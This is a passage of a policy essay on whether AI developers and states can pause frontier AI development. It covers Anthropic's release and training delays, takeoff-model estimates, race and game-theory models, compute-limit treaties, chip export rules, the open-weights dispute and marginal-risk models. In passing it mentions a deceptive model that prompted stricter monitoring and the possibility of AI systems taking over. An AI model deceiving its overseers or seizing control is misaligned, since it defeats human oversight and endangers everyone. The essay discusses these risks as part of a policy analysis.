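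News reports tended to merge the pretraining delay with two others that Amodei disclosed in the same essay. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes him on both. Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect harmful requests. It had also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it tested the model further and strengthened its monitoring. Delaying a release keeps a finished model away from customers, including malicious ones. Limiting staff use slows Anthropic's own research, and delaying pretraining postpones the capability itself.

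Anthropic adopted a waiting period as an experiment. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research into making future models more capable. Amodei wants legislation to impose a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, on the whole industry.

The stated purpose of most of these measures was to fix a problem at the company itself, such as leaky containment or a deceptive model. The company keeps the benefit of the fix even if a rival overtakes it in the meantime. Better security around model weights also affects rivals, because it blocks theft, one of the ways they keep up.

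Restraint may generally be very expensive for a company, as the futility argument assumes, but Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement of the pause (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). One morning's trading in a newly listed company is weak evidence, but it gives no sign that investors expected a heavy loss.

### How much time do these measures buy?

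The AI Futures Project has a computer model of how quickly AI will improve once it does much of the research on its own successors. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) used the project's modelling to estimate the effects of Anthropic's measures and of Amodei's proposal. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the latest version of the model to estimate how long waiting periods would delay superintelligence.

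| Measure | What it delays | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
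| 60- to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months | Lifland |

Lifland's figures are medians of wide distributions. He assumes that companies maintain the waiting period throughout the takeoff, when AI rapidly speeds up its own development. For the 60- to 90-day wait, he also generously assumes that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

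A six-week delay would gain only two or three days, mainly because Anthropic's other research continues. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) warns that delaying training leaves an "algorithmic overhang", in which better methods accumulate and go into the next run when it starts. Capabilities also advance outside pretraining, one of the weaknesses Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) discuss in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*.

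In a footnote that Rojas quotes, Amodei says that smaller-scale research will make up for "some (but far from all) of the delay", but if the modelling is right, it will make up for about 95%. The two may be describing different delays, since a particular model can arrive weeks late while dangerous capabilities in general arrive only days late. Lifland himself thinks the modelling slightly underestimates the effect.

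A 14-day wait does more than a six-week delay because it applies again to each new model and slows the cycle in which AI improves AI. But Gould and Bostock find the effect modest, because researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse. The mathematician Olle Häggström makes a cruder estimate in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). He assumes that six more generations of Claude remain before Anthropic can no longer stop its AI, and that nothing advances during each wait, for a total delay of 6 × 14 = 84 days. If research continues during the waits, as Gould and Bostock assume, the delay is less than half as long.

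None of these figures seems to describe Anthropic waiting while OpenAI and Google continue. The 60- to 90-day estimates are for a legal requirement on every frontier company. An example simulation that Lifland links to has one American "leading lab" and one Chinese one, so no second American company can overtake the first. Gould and Bostock set out to test Amodei's proposal that AI companies as a group should wait. The estimates for the 14-day wait are therefore best read as the effect if all the leading American companies adopted it, or if a company with a clear lead did. If Anthropic adopted it alone, with rivals close behind, the delay would probably be shorter, unless those rivals followed its example.

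Both sets of estimates rest on the same group's model of takeoff, so they are not independent. ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, built a variant in which AI improves only slowly at judging whether research results will hold up in real use. In this variant, AI outperforms top experts in February 2029. If its judgment instead improves at the AI Futures Project's faster rate, the date is June 2027. Changing this one uncertain assumption moves the date by 20 months, several times the effect of any waiting period in the table.

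Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day wait gains about a third of a year, much less than the extra year or two Amodei hopes for.

### Why the size of a lead matters

A halt can also change how careful the remaining developers are. The standard treatment is Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), a mathematical model of teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a given capability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus s wins, and its AI is safe with probability s. A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams.

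Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by cutting its own safety below s − Δ, so winning is worth at most s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The follower has no reason to cut corners as long as

(1 − e)s ≥ s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader can therefore set its safety level as high as Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1. With an enmity (e) of 0.5 and a lead (Δ) of 0.2, it chooses 0.4 and runs a 60% risk of disaster. If its lead halves, the risk rises to 80%.

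More rivals usually mean less caution too, because the gap between the best two teams tends to be smaller. If the teams' capabilities are distributed uniformly at random within some range, the average gap between the best two of n teams is 1/(n + 1) of that range, or a third with two teams and a sixth with five.

Stopping alone has mixed effects. If the leader pauses and then rejoins the race, its lead (Δ) shrinks, so the eventual winner takes fewer precautions. The effect of leaving for good depends on the developer's place in the race. If the runner-up leaves, the average gap between the top two teams doubles. If the leader leaves, the second and third teams become the top two, and the average gap between them is no larger than the old one.

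In this model, all the teams have the same values and a follower's speed does not depend on the leader's, so the model can't show whether a halt would benefit reckless developers in particular, or how large k is.

### Would a halt hand the lead to someone worse?

Opponents of unilateral halts mostly worry about who would lead afterwards. Amodei worries about authoritarian states, though he also rejects a pause because of AI's benefits and because he believes developers can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Decker (2026), in *Three Points on AI Safety*, worries about commercial competitors. He argues that monitoring a training run closely, or delaying when something looks risky, costs money that a company can afford only if it has a lead. If the leading companies paused now, he argues, the trailing ones would catch up and everyone would take more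 risks. Mechanize, whose founders argue for building AI faster, sponsored the post, though Decker says his views are independent.

This is a serious objection, and the race model supports part of it. But the objection assumes that the current leader is more careful than whoever would replace it, and every leader tends to believe this about itself. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026) argues that the plan in which careful companies race ahead to gain time for safety and an openly nationalist plan to dominate AI "amount to basically the exact same thing" in practice. He prefers rules of conduct that still work when everyone follows them.

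Buterin was answering Scott Alexander, whose *Against SURA* started a long argument in November. SURA stands for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", the view that careful companies, employees and countries should stop regardless of what others do. Mowshowitz (2026) summarises Alexander's case in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. Alexander would most like a global pause but doubts it will happen. If it doesn't, he thinks the best hope is that the most careful companies reach the critical stage first and use their lead to work on safety. Companies that stop now would lose that lead.

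Mowshowitz thinks Alexander is right to plan for the failure of a global pause. Unlike Alexander, he expects that reasonable calls to stop, and resignations by worried employees, would help on balance even if the race continues. In a later reply, quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), Alexander says his second choice is a pause among the most careful companies, though he accepts that they might fail to arrange one.

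Many campaigners object that nobody is asking for a unilateral halt. Alexander's satirical dialogue, *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, mocks an opponent who hears "unilateral" whenever a supporter says "bilateral". It quotes David Krueger, the keynote speaker at a round of protests for a pause, who proposes a conditional pause among company leaders, then one between the United States and China, and then an international one. "Notice how no step here involves 'US unilaterally pauses'", Alexander writes. PauseAI and Yudkowsky also ask mainly for an international halt.

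Krueger's reply is fair to those campaigns, but some people do support stopping alone. Häggström wants Anthropic to stop unconditionally, and the director of PauseAI US thinks a unilateral pause would be better than none. The AI Futures Project wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to buy time and partly to show China that it is serious. If negotiations then failed and China seemed determined to race, the project would want the country to resume, as slowly as it could without losing. Lifland explains that getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead.

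There is a little evidence that other companies follow when one acts alone. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. In September Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. By mid-November OpenAI had announced agreements with four outside assessors, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). But OpenAI had its own reasons to do this after its troubles that summer, and letting in assessors is a far smaller sacrifice than halting. It is too early to tell whether anyone will copy Anthropic's pretraining delay.

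*Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) proposes a pause that a company could try without relying entirely on others to follow. The company would stop its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller capability experiments, and move the staff to alignment and products. It would define the pause to suit its own teams, which is much easier than agreeing on a definition with competitors, and would resume training if nobody joined in. In the lead-and-follower model, a company that resumes before its rival catches up gains time equal to the full length of the pause and loses only part of its lead.

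Alexander treats a conditional promise to pause as an easier request than an outright pause. Irving disagrees, because to keep such a promise a company has to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals have stopped, and he thinks companies seldom act on such evidence.

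## Can developers and states stop together?

The futility argument assumes that rivals will keep developing powerful AI whatever anyone else does. But they race partly because of what they expect each other to do.

### A game with two players

Suppose two developers, or two countries, each choose to race or to restrain themselves. The table shows what each outcome is worth to the player making the choice.

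| Choice | If the other restrains itself | If the other races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 4 | 1 |

If one player holds back, the other gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back too. If one player races, the other gets 1 by racing too and 0 by holding back. Racing is better in both cases, so both players race and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma. A promise to stop achieves nothing here, because each player gains by breaking it.

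The payoff of 4 for racing alone makes sense only if winning the race is good for the winner. Suppose a player who races alone has a probability p of losing control of what it builds, and that this outcome is worth 0 to it. Racing alone is then worth 4(1 − p), which is less than the 3 from mutual restraint once p exceeds 25%. At p = 50%, it is worth 2. Above 25%, a player who expects the other to hold back does best by holding back too, so mutual restraint is stable.

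Mutual racing can also be stable, since a player whose rival races still gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Whether both race or both hold back depends on trust. Let q be the probability that the other player holds back. With p at 50%, the expected payoff is 3q for restraint and 2q + (1 − q) for racing, so restraint is better if q is above one half. With p at 30%, q has to be above about 83%. Two governments that both dread a race could therefore still race because neither is sure the other will hold back. But an agreement between them only has to reassure each side about the other, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma it has to change the payoffs.

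Much of the disagreement about pauses may come from different estimates of p, the risk of losing control. Someone who puts p at 5% values racing alone at 3.8 and still faces the prisoner's dilemma.

Rivals also face the same choice repeatedly. Suppose they choose once a year, and each restrains itself until the other races, then races for ever after. Let T be the payoff from racing against a restrained rival, R the payoff from mutual restraint and P the payoff from mutual racing. The discount factor, δ, is the weight a player gives to next year's payoff relative to this year's. Keeping the agreement is worth R/(1 − δ) in total. Breaking it pays T once and P every year after that, so restraint holds if

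R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ), which simplifies to δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With the payoffs in the table, the discount factor δ must be at least (4 − 3)/(4 − 1), or 1/3, which even an impatient government could meet. If the payoff for breaking the agreement is 20 instead of 4, the minimum rises to 17/19, or about 0.89. The discount factor also has to allow for the chance that the game ends. If that chance is 15% a year, δ can't be higher than 0.85, which is below 0.89, so the agreement fails.

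### When one win would be final

A forum essay, *Why I Think Pause is Impossible*, argues that superintelligence would leave no later round in which to punish a cheat. Once one actor's AI improves too fast for the others to keep up, they have to give in. In the notation above, the cheat collects T every year instead of once. Since T/(1 − δ) is larger than R/(1 − δ) for any δ, even a patient actor gains more by cheating than by keeping the agreement.

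The essay also argues that nobody could detect cheating in time. Everyone would know within minutes if a country used a nuclear weapon, but a research programme could look like ordinary safety work until it crossed the decisive threshold. Because governments can't estimate how likely a rival is to cheat, the essay compares the worst cases. A country that pauses might end up permanently under its rival's control, while one that cheats and gets caught faces sanctions or military strikes, which it would probably survive. The essay concedes in a footnote that this comparison is contestable if the punishment is nuclear war.

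A commenter replies that the winners may be the AI systems themselves, in which case the cheater loses along with everyone else. In the model, a permanent win that carries a probability p of disaster is worth 4(1 − p) a year, which is worse than restraint if p is above 25%. If an AI takeover can happen, the worst result of cheating is also at least as bad as the worst result of pausing, so comparing worst cases no longer favors cheating.

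The same commenter says that a pause gives researchers time to make p smaller. That is its purpose, but cheating becomes more attractive as p falls. The commenter accepts that maintaining a pause towards its end would be a difficult problem of its own. The essay's author answers that a pause also gives an advantage to those most willing to break it, who are likely to be the most reckless.

Even a permanent win leaves room for an agreement if inspectors are good enough. Suppose they catch a cheat in time with probability c, after which both sides race. Cheating is then worth (1 − c)T + cP a year, and restraint is better if

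c > (T − R)/(T − P).

The fraction of cheats that inspectors need to catch is the same as before, at least a third when the prize is 4 and about 89% when it is 20. If the winner has an even chance of losing control, the prize of 20 is worth 10 and the fraction falls to 78%. The essay's argument therefore implies that a pause would need very good inspection, which may or may not be possible.

### What inspectors could check

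Most proposals for verification start with hardware. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, which are expensive and come from a few suppliers. The data centres that house them use so much electricity that they are hard to hide. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), compares chips to uranium, which gave the countries that controlled it a way to limit the spread of nuclear weapons.

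The most detailed plan comes from Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. Their agreement would begin with the United States and China and expand to as many countries as possible. Its main limits are:

- a ban on any training run of more than 10^24 computing operations;
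- approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations;
- a ban on keeping more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside monitored facilities.

Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performs about 10^15 useful operations a second, together they would take about two years to reach the training limit of 10^24 operations, so somebody with an unmonitored cluster of this size could break the limit only very slowly. The limit is strict enough that developers could not legally retrain the open-weight models DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 operations, or gpt-oss-120b, which took about 5 × 10^24.

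Intelligence agencies and police would look for existing chips using sales records, electricity consumption, surprise inspections and whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues reject voluntary registration because each side would assume the other was hiding chips. Inspectors would need continuous physical access to the hardware until engineers developed tamper-resistant on-chip monitoring.

Software is a harder problem. The essay points out that danger depends on what a model can do, and computing power is only a rough guide to that. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given capability falls by two-thirds every year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^25 operations today would take 10^24 in about two years, which would bring it within the limit. A job that needs 1,000 chips today would fit on 16 in less than four years. Progress can also be sudden.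 The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the required computing by a factor of about seven on its own.

A halt that covered only large training runs would therefore weaken every year, as the compute needed to reach any given capability fell. So Scher and colleagues would also ban research into better general-purpose training methods, though they admit that restricting research is usually a bad idea. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, few enough to monitor through interviews and whistleblower schemes. The research ban is probably the weakest part of the plan, because developing a better algorithm doesn't require a large building or show up in electricity records.

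One estimate is that an American pause alone would gain around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A pause by both the US and China without global enforcement would probably last a couple of years, until the next-closest actor caught up.

### Treaties, tools and threats

The halt agreement is the most demanding of several current proposals, and its proponents say the political will for it does not exist. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement by employees of frontier AI companies, asks only that the US government back international work on methods and institutions that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. It doesn't call for a pause or say what should trigger one. One copy lists 1,386 signatories, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

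The statement says that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, adds in a personal comment that no actor is willing to stop on its own. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed partly to help establish "common knowledge" that developers may need to coordinate. In the two-player game, such common knowledge raises q, each player's confidence in the other. However, public signatures are easy to give, and they would not reassure a government that thinks its rival has a secret project.

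Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, and his colleagues, a former chief executive of Google and the founder of the data company Scale AI, propose a different plan that does not depend on trust. They think voluntary pauses by companies can't stop states from competing for military advantage. A state that races for dominance threatens its rivals whether it loses control of its AI or keeps it, so they expect those rivals to sabotage the project. The sabotage could range from covertly degrading a training run to physically attacking a data centre. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction, and argue that it already describes the relationship between the leading powers.

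The threat of sabotage makes racing alone less valuable, even without a treaty. But sabotage requires the same information that inspectors would need. A rival can't sabotage a project it doesn't know about, and if it mistakes an ordinary data centre for one, it could start a war. To reduce these dangers, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that states clearly communicate how they would escalate, disclose some of what their data centres are doing, and build them far from cities. A government that accepted all this would be partway to an inspection agreement.

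This kind of deterrence is meant for states. The measures proposed against terrorists are tracking high-end chips, protecting model weights from theft, and encouraging companies to detect malicious use. Protecting weights from theft doesn't help if the developer has published them.

Scher and colleagues want their agreement phased in, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. If governments took that route, the early steps would look rather like the talks the United States and China have begun.

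### Where the talks stand

At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, the United States and China agreed to start a new round of talks on AI safety. Former officials quoted in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) thought the talks would give Washington useful information about China's progress and vulnerabilities. The first meeting took place in September, while President Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails on AI, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026).

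Later that month, during President Xi's visit to the United States, the two governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes announcements from the two sides that are nearly identical apart from the dialogue's name, which is the Super Intelligence Dialogue for the White House and the AI Dialogue for China's State Council. The next meeting was due by November, as *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) also reported.

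Trump and Xi met again that month in Shenzhen. After returning, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). According to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither side has explained how the agreement will work.

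None of these announcements limits what anyone may train. The incident channel could still help, because a government that sees something alarming can ask about it before assuming the worst. Companies and governments are also much more willing to discuss a joint slowdown than they were a year ago. But the two countries are a long way from letting each other's inspectors into their data centres.

### The November chip rule

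The United States is also trying to slow Chinese AI without China's consent. It introduced export controls on advanced chips in October 2022 and has both tightened and loosened them since. In January 2026 the Commerce Department loosened them through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for certain chips bound for China and Macau.

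The United States tightened its export controls on chips with a rule that took effect on 19 November. Chinese companies had been able to use restricted American chips by renting time on them in other countries, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the rule as a way to close that route. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides significant computing power to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. Data centres that already provide such services have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also adds licence requirements for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia,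 Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because the government fears that chips are reaching China through them.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. An H100 has about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s in one data centre or a group of linked ones. At the speed assumed earlier, that many chips could perform 10^24 operations in about two weeks. DeepSeek-R1 required 4 × 10^24, which would take them about two months. The rule makes frontier training harder for Chinese companies, but they could still carry out training runs that the proposed halt agreement would forbid.

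It is hard to say whether controls like these help or hurt the chances of an agreement. They show that a government can track chips, and they give the United States something to offer in negotiations. But they also give China a strong reason to build its own supply chain. Future inspectors would then have more factories to watch, and the United States would have influence over fewer of them.

### What open release does to an agreement

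No agreement can recall the models that developers have already published. Under the limits that Scher and colleagues propose, people could also keep running them without supervision. An H200 has about the same processing speed as an H100 but more memory, and sixteen H200s hold about 2.3 terabytes, enough for Kimi K3 at four bits per parameter. People could also retrain the models, since runs below 10^22 operations would need no approval. Sixteen chips would take about a week to perform that many operations.

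A halt would slow the arrival of stronger open models, because the companies that publish them need large training runs as much as their closed competitors do. It would also deprive those companies of stronger closed models to distil. Openly available models would still become more capable as people found better ways to use and retrain them, but probably much more slowly than they do now.

Open release makes it more important that developers and states agree early to stop. Once a dangerous model is public, limits on training come too late, and governments would have to control who runs AI as well as who trains it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this would require more invasive measures, and they give that as a reason to halt before developers have trained such a model.

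A company that publishes a model trained above the limit reveals to inspectors that it broke the rules, and experts can study the model to estimate how much computing went into it. A laboratory that wanted to cheat would therefore keep its model secret, at least at first. The low-resource attackers who depend on public releases would then gain nothing from the breach until somebody leaked or published the model.

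### The dispute over banning open weights

Kimi K3 brought these issues into American politics in July 2026. Trump administration officials had explored ways to discourage American companies from using Chinese models, including procurement restrictions and cybersecurity warnings. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), which summarises reporting by Axios, says that in 2025 the Commerce Department also considered adding several Chinese laboratories to its Entity List. Americans would then have needed a licence to access those laboratories' technology.

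On 24 July, 25 companies and groups published an open letter against restrictions. Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta were among the first signatories, but OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not (Constantin, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*). OpenAI and Google signed soon afterwards, and the version in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) has more than 250 names.

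The letter argues that open models lower costs, increase competition and free customers from dependence on a single supplier. It concedes that developers cannot control weights once they are published and that modified versions are hard to trace. But it says that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that more people looking for flaws will find and fix more of them. It also warns that closed models create a few points of failure that attackers can breach. The signatories claim that openness helps defenders more than attackers, which evidence could in principle confirm or refute. They do not claim that attackers will get everything anyway.

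By then Anthropic was the most prominent company that had not signed, and Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports accusations that Anthropic wanted to protect its closed models from competition. Amodei replied on 27 July in Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models* that the company had never advocated a ban and that open models without dangerous capabilities were a public good.

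His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI and use it for conquest or repression. It doesn't matter for this whether the government publishes the model, and the most dangerous one might be secret. His second fear is misuse by attackers, along with alignment failures. He says that open models may carry a higher risk of this than closed ones, but that banning American businesses from using them would not help, since "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses".

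Amodei wants three other measures: tighter controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He disagrees with the letter about defence, arguing that in biology a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while producing and distributing a defence would take years even in the best case. He would use pre-release testing to settle such questions, including whether open models are riskier at all.

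Harry Godfrey of the Little Tech Association, which represents nearly 200 start-ups, opposed any ban as "an existential threat to hundreds of companies" that use open models. *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (2026) quotes him alongside Amodei's reply. The law firm Mishcon de Reya doubted Anthropic's alternative to a ban. In *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models*, the firm found Anthropic's cybersecurity concerns credible but warned that restricting access could favour large AI companies and would not stop sophisticated actors.

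The US government has so far not banned Chinese open-weight models. By mid-October, it had put no Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). In November, officials discussed making companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) gives the example of Airbnb, whose customer service agent runs on Alibaba's Qwen. The November chip rule removed the export classification for AI model weights, which the Biden administration had introduced in January 2025 and the Trump administration had declined to enforce.

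A national ban would do little about misuse because it binds only people within the country's reach. Moonshot could keep publishing models from Beijing, and people elsewhere could keep downloading them. Someone in the United States willing to attack a power grid is unlikely to obey a download ban. Forbidding American companies to publish models would not currently lower the best capability available for download, because the best open model is Chinese.

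Chip controls affect foreign publishers to the extent that they need American hardware. Safety tests could affect them only if their own governments required the tests. Anthropic accepts that testing would have to be global to work and that the Chinese Communist Party would have to agree. Amodei thinks agreement may be possible on biological weapons, because preventing them is in China's interest too.

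## Who is delayed when access is restricted?

Withholding a model delays only the people who can't get the same capability elsewhere. In the futility argument, those people are attackers without money. This is partly right, but many defenders also have to wait, and many attackers are neither rich nor poor.

### Marginal risk

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) proposed judging open models by their marginal risk, the extra risk they create compared with closed models or older tools such as web search. An open model that repeats information about a virus from Wikipedia adds almost no marginal risk, even if its answers look alarming.

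To estimate marginal risk, an analyst has to name the attacker and the method, estimate how much harm would happen without open models, and check how well existing defences work. Evidence about the model itself is of little use until this is done. The analyst should also consider how easily defenders could adapt, and state any assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven studies of misuse against these steps and found six of them incomplete. Those six could still be right, but on their own they did not show that open models had increased the risk.

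Kapoor and colleagues worked through two cases. They found a low marginal risk for the automated search for software flaws, because hackers already had free tools for it and defenders could use AI for the same job. They found a considerable marginal risk for fake sexual images of real people, because anyone could retrain an open image model to depict a particular person, many such models ran on a phone, and users could easily get round the guardrails.

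The finding on software flaws depended on the assumption that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders. That assumption was reasonable in February 2024, but it needs rechecking now that an open model can cheaply turn security fixes into working attacks. The evidence on biology has changed too. Kapoor and colleagues cited two studies in which language models gave people little more access to dangerous biological information than the internet did. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes a March 2026 trial in which novices with access to several leading models did biosecurity tasks about four times as accurately as novices with only internet search.

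Marginal risk also depends on what a model is compared with. On a test of biological troubleshooting, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model, and the leading open models of the time did about as well. So gpt-oss-120b added little risk compared with those open models, but it may have added a lot compared with a search engine.

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* calls these a post-AI and a pre-AI baseline, and finds that developers are inconsistent in which one they use. With a post-AI baseline, a release can look harmless because an earlier release already did the damage. If each new model adds one percentage point to the yearly chance of a major attack, and every developer considers one point acceptable, ten releases add ten points even though each stayed within the accepted limit. *Intolerable Risk Threshold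 Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) therefore warns developers not to justify an open release by comparing it with their previous one, since nobody can withdraw either.

Some companies have written a version of the futility argument into their safety frameworks. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of 13 published frameworks considered risk relative to competitors' models. OpenAI's framework allowed it to relax its safeguards if a rival released a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards, provided that this did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm.

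Williams and colleagues doubt that a company can judge a rival's model and safeguards from the outside, when it can barely judge its own. A second unsafe model can also do harm even if an attacker already has another that serves the same purpose. Some harms, such as damage to users' mental health, grow with the number of people using unsafe models, and an attacker may be able to do more with two slightly different models than with either alone.

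### A model of who waits

Daniel Commey's *Who Does Withholding Delay?* turns marginal risk into a separate calculation for each group of people. Suppose a developer withholds a model. Each actor then finds an adequate substitute after a random time, by stealing one, building one, distilling one or waiting for a rival's release. The actor's rate, λ, measures how quickly this tends to happen. If λ is a rate per year, the average wait is 1/λ years, and the chance of having a substitute by time t is

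1 − e^(−λt).

Releasing the model raises that chance to 1, so it helps only in the cases where the actor would still have been waiting. If the capability is worth q to the actor, release adds an average of

q × e^(−λt)

to what the actor can do at time t. The table uses the paper's baseline rates for well-resourced attackers and defenders, and a rate of almost zero for low-resource attackers.

| Actor | λ per year | Average wait | Gain from release at 6 months | At 1 year | At 2 years |
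|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-resourced attackers | 0.95 | 1.05 years | 0.62q | 0.39q | 0.15q |
| Defenders | 0.70 | 1.43 years | 0.70q | 0.50q | 0.25q |
| Low-resource attackers | Near 0 | Very long | Nearly q | Nearly q | Nearly q |

After a year, withholding a model has delayed defenders more than it has delayed well-resourced attackers. Defenders such as volunteer software maintainers and small organisations can't steal a model or run a large distillation operation. A company that withholds a model to protect them may leave them further behind the strongest attackers than they would otherwise have been.

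But withholding affects low-resource attackers most, as proponents of the futility argument claim. The table doesn't support the stronger claim that restriction delays *only* these attackers. For that to be true, λ would have to be extremely high for well-resourced attackers, but at the baseline rate 39% of them still lack a substitute after a year.

Commey also totals access over all future years, weighting later years less. With a discount rate of ρ, an actor denied access loses the equivalent of 1/(λ + ρ) years of it. At the paper's ρ of 0.35, well-resourced attackers lose 0.77 years, defenders 0.95 and low-resource attackers about 2.9. Restriction leaves well-resourced attackers with more access than defenders if and only if the attackers' λ is higher.

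The effect of a release depends on how useful the capability is to each side, as well as how fast each would find a substitute. The paper's baseline sets usefulness, q, at 1.10 for well-resourced attackers and 0.95 for defenders, which narrows the gap between their gains at one year to 0.43 against 0.47. In a more extreme example from the paper, attackers find substitutes four times as fast as defenders (λ = 2 against 0.5), but the capability is five times as useful to them. After a year, release adds 5e^(−2), or about 0.68, to the attackers' capability and e^(−0.5), or about 0.61, to the defenders'. Attackers gain more in this case, even though most of them would have had a substitute by then anyway.

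*The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), which models release as a game, also concludes that the capability gap between attacker and defender matters more than how capable they both are. When both move from GPT-4o to Claude Mythos Preview, the frequency of attacks rises from 0.27 to 0.34, but the defender's welfare hardly changes. This comparison includes only one attacker, who always keeps pace with the defender, so it is a poor guide to what happens when a release creates new attackers.

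### When faster attackers favour release

The faster well-resourced attackers would find a substitute, the less there is to gain by withholding a model from them. In the simplest version of Commey's model, this produces a threshold. Let H be the total harm that well-resourced attackers would do if they had the capability from the start. Let N be the value of release to everyone else: the benefits to defenders and ordinary users, minus misuse by low-resource attackers and the cost of being unable to recall the model. After some rearranging, the advantage of release over controlled access is

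N − H × ρ/(λ + ρ),

where λ is the rate for well-resourced attackers. The subtracted part is the extra harm they do because release gives them the capability sooner. It shrinks as λ rises, and release becomes the better choice once

λ > ρ(H/N − 1).

For example, if H = 10, N = 4 and ρ = 0.35, the threshold is 0.35 × 1.5, or about 0.53, so release is better if well-resourced attackers would find a substitute within 1.9 years on average. Commey also shows that the threshold usually falls when working in large numbers makes defenders more productive, because they then gain more from release.

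A threshold exists only if N lies between 0 and H. If N is greater than H, the benefits are so large that release is better even if well-resourced attackers could never find a substitute. If N is negative, because low-resource attackers would do more damage than everyone else would gain, controlled access is better no matter how quickly well-resourced attackers could find a substitute.

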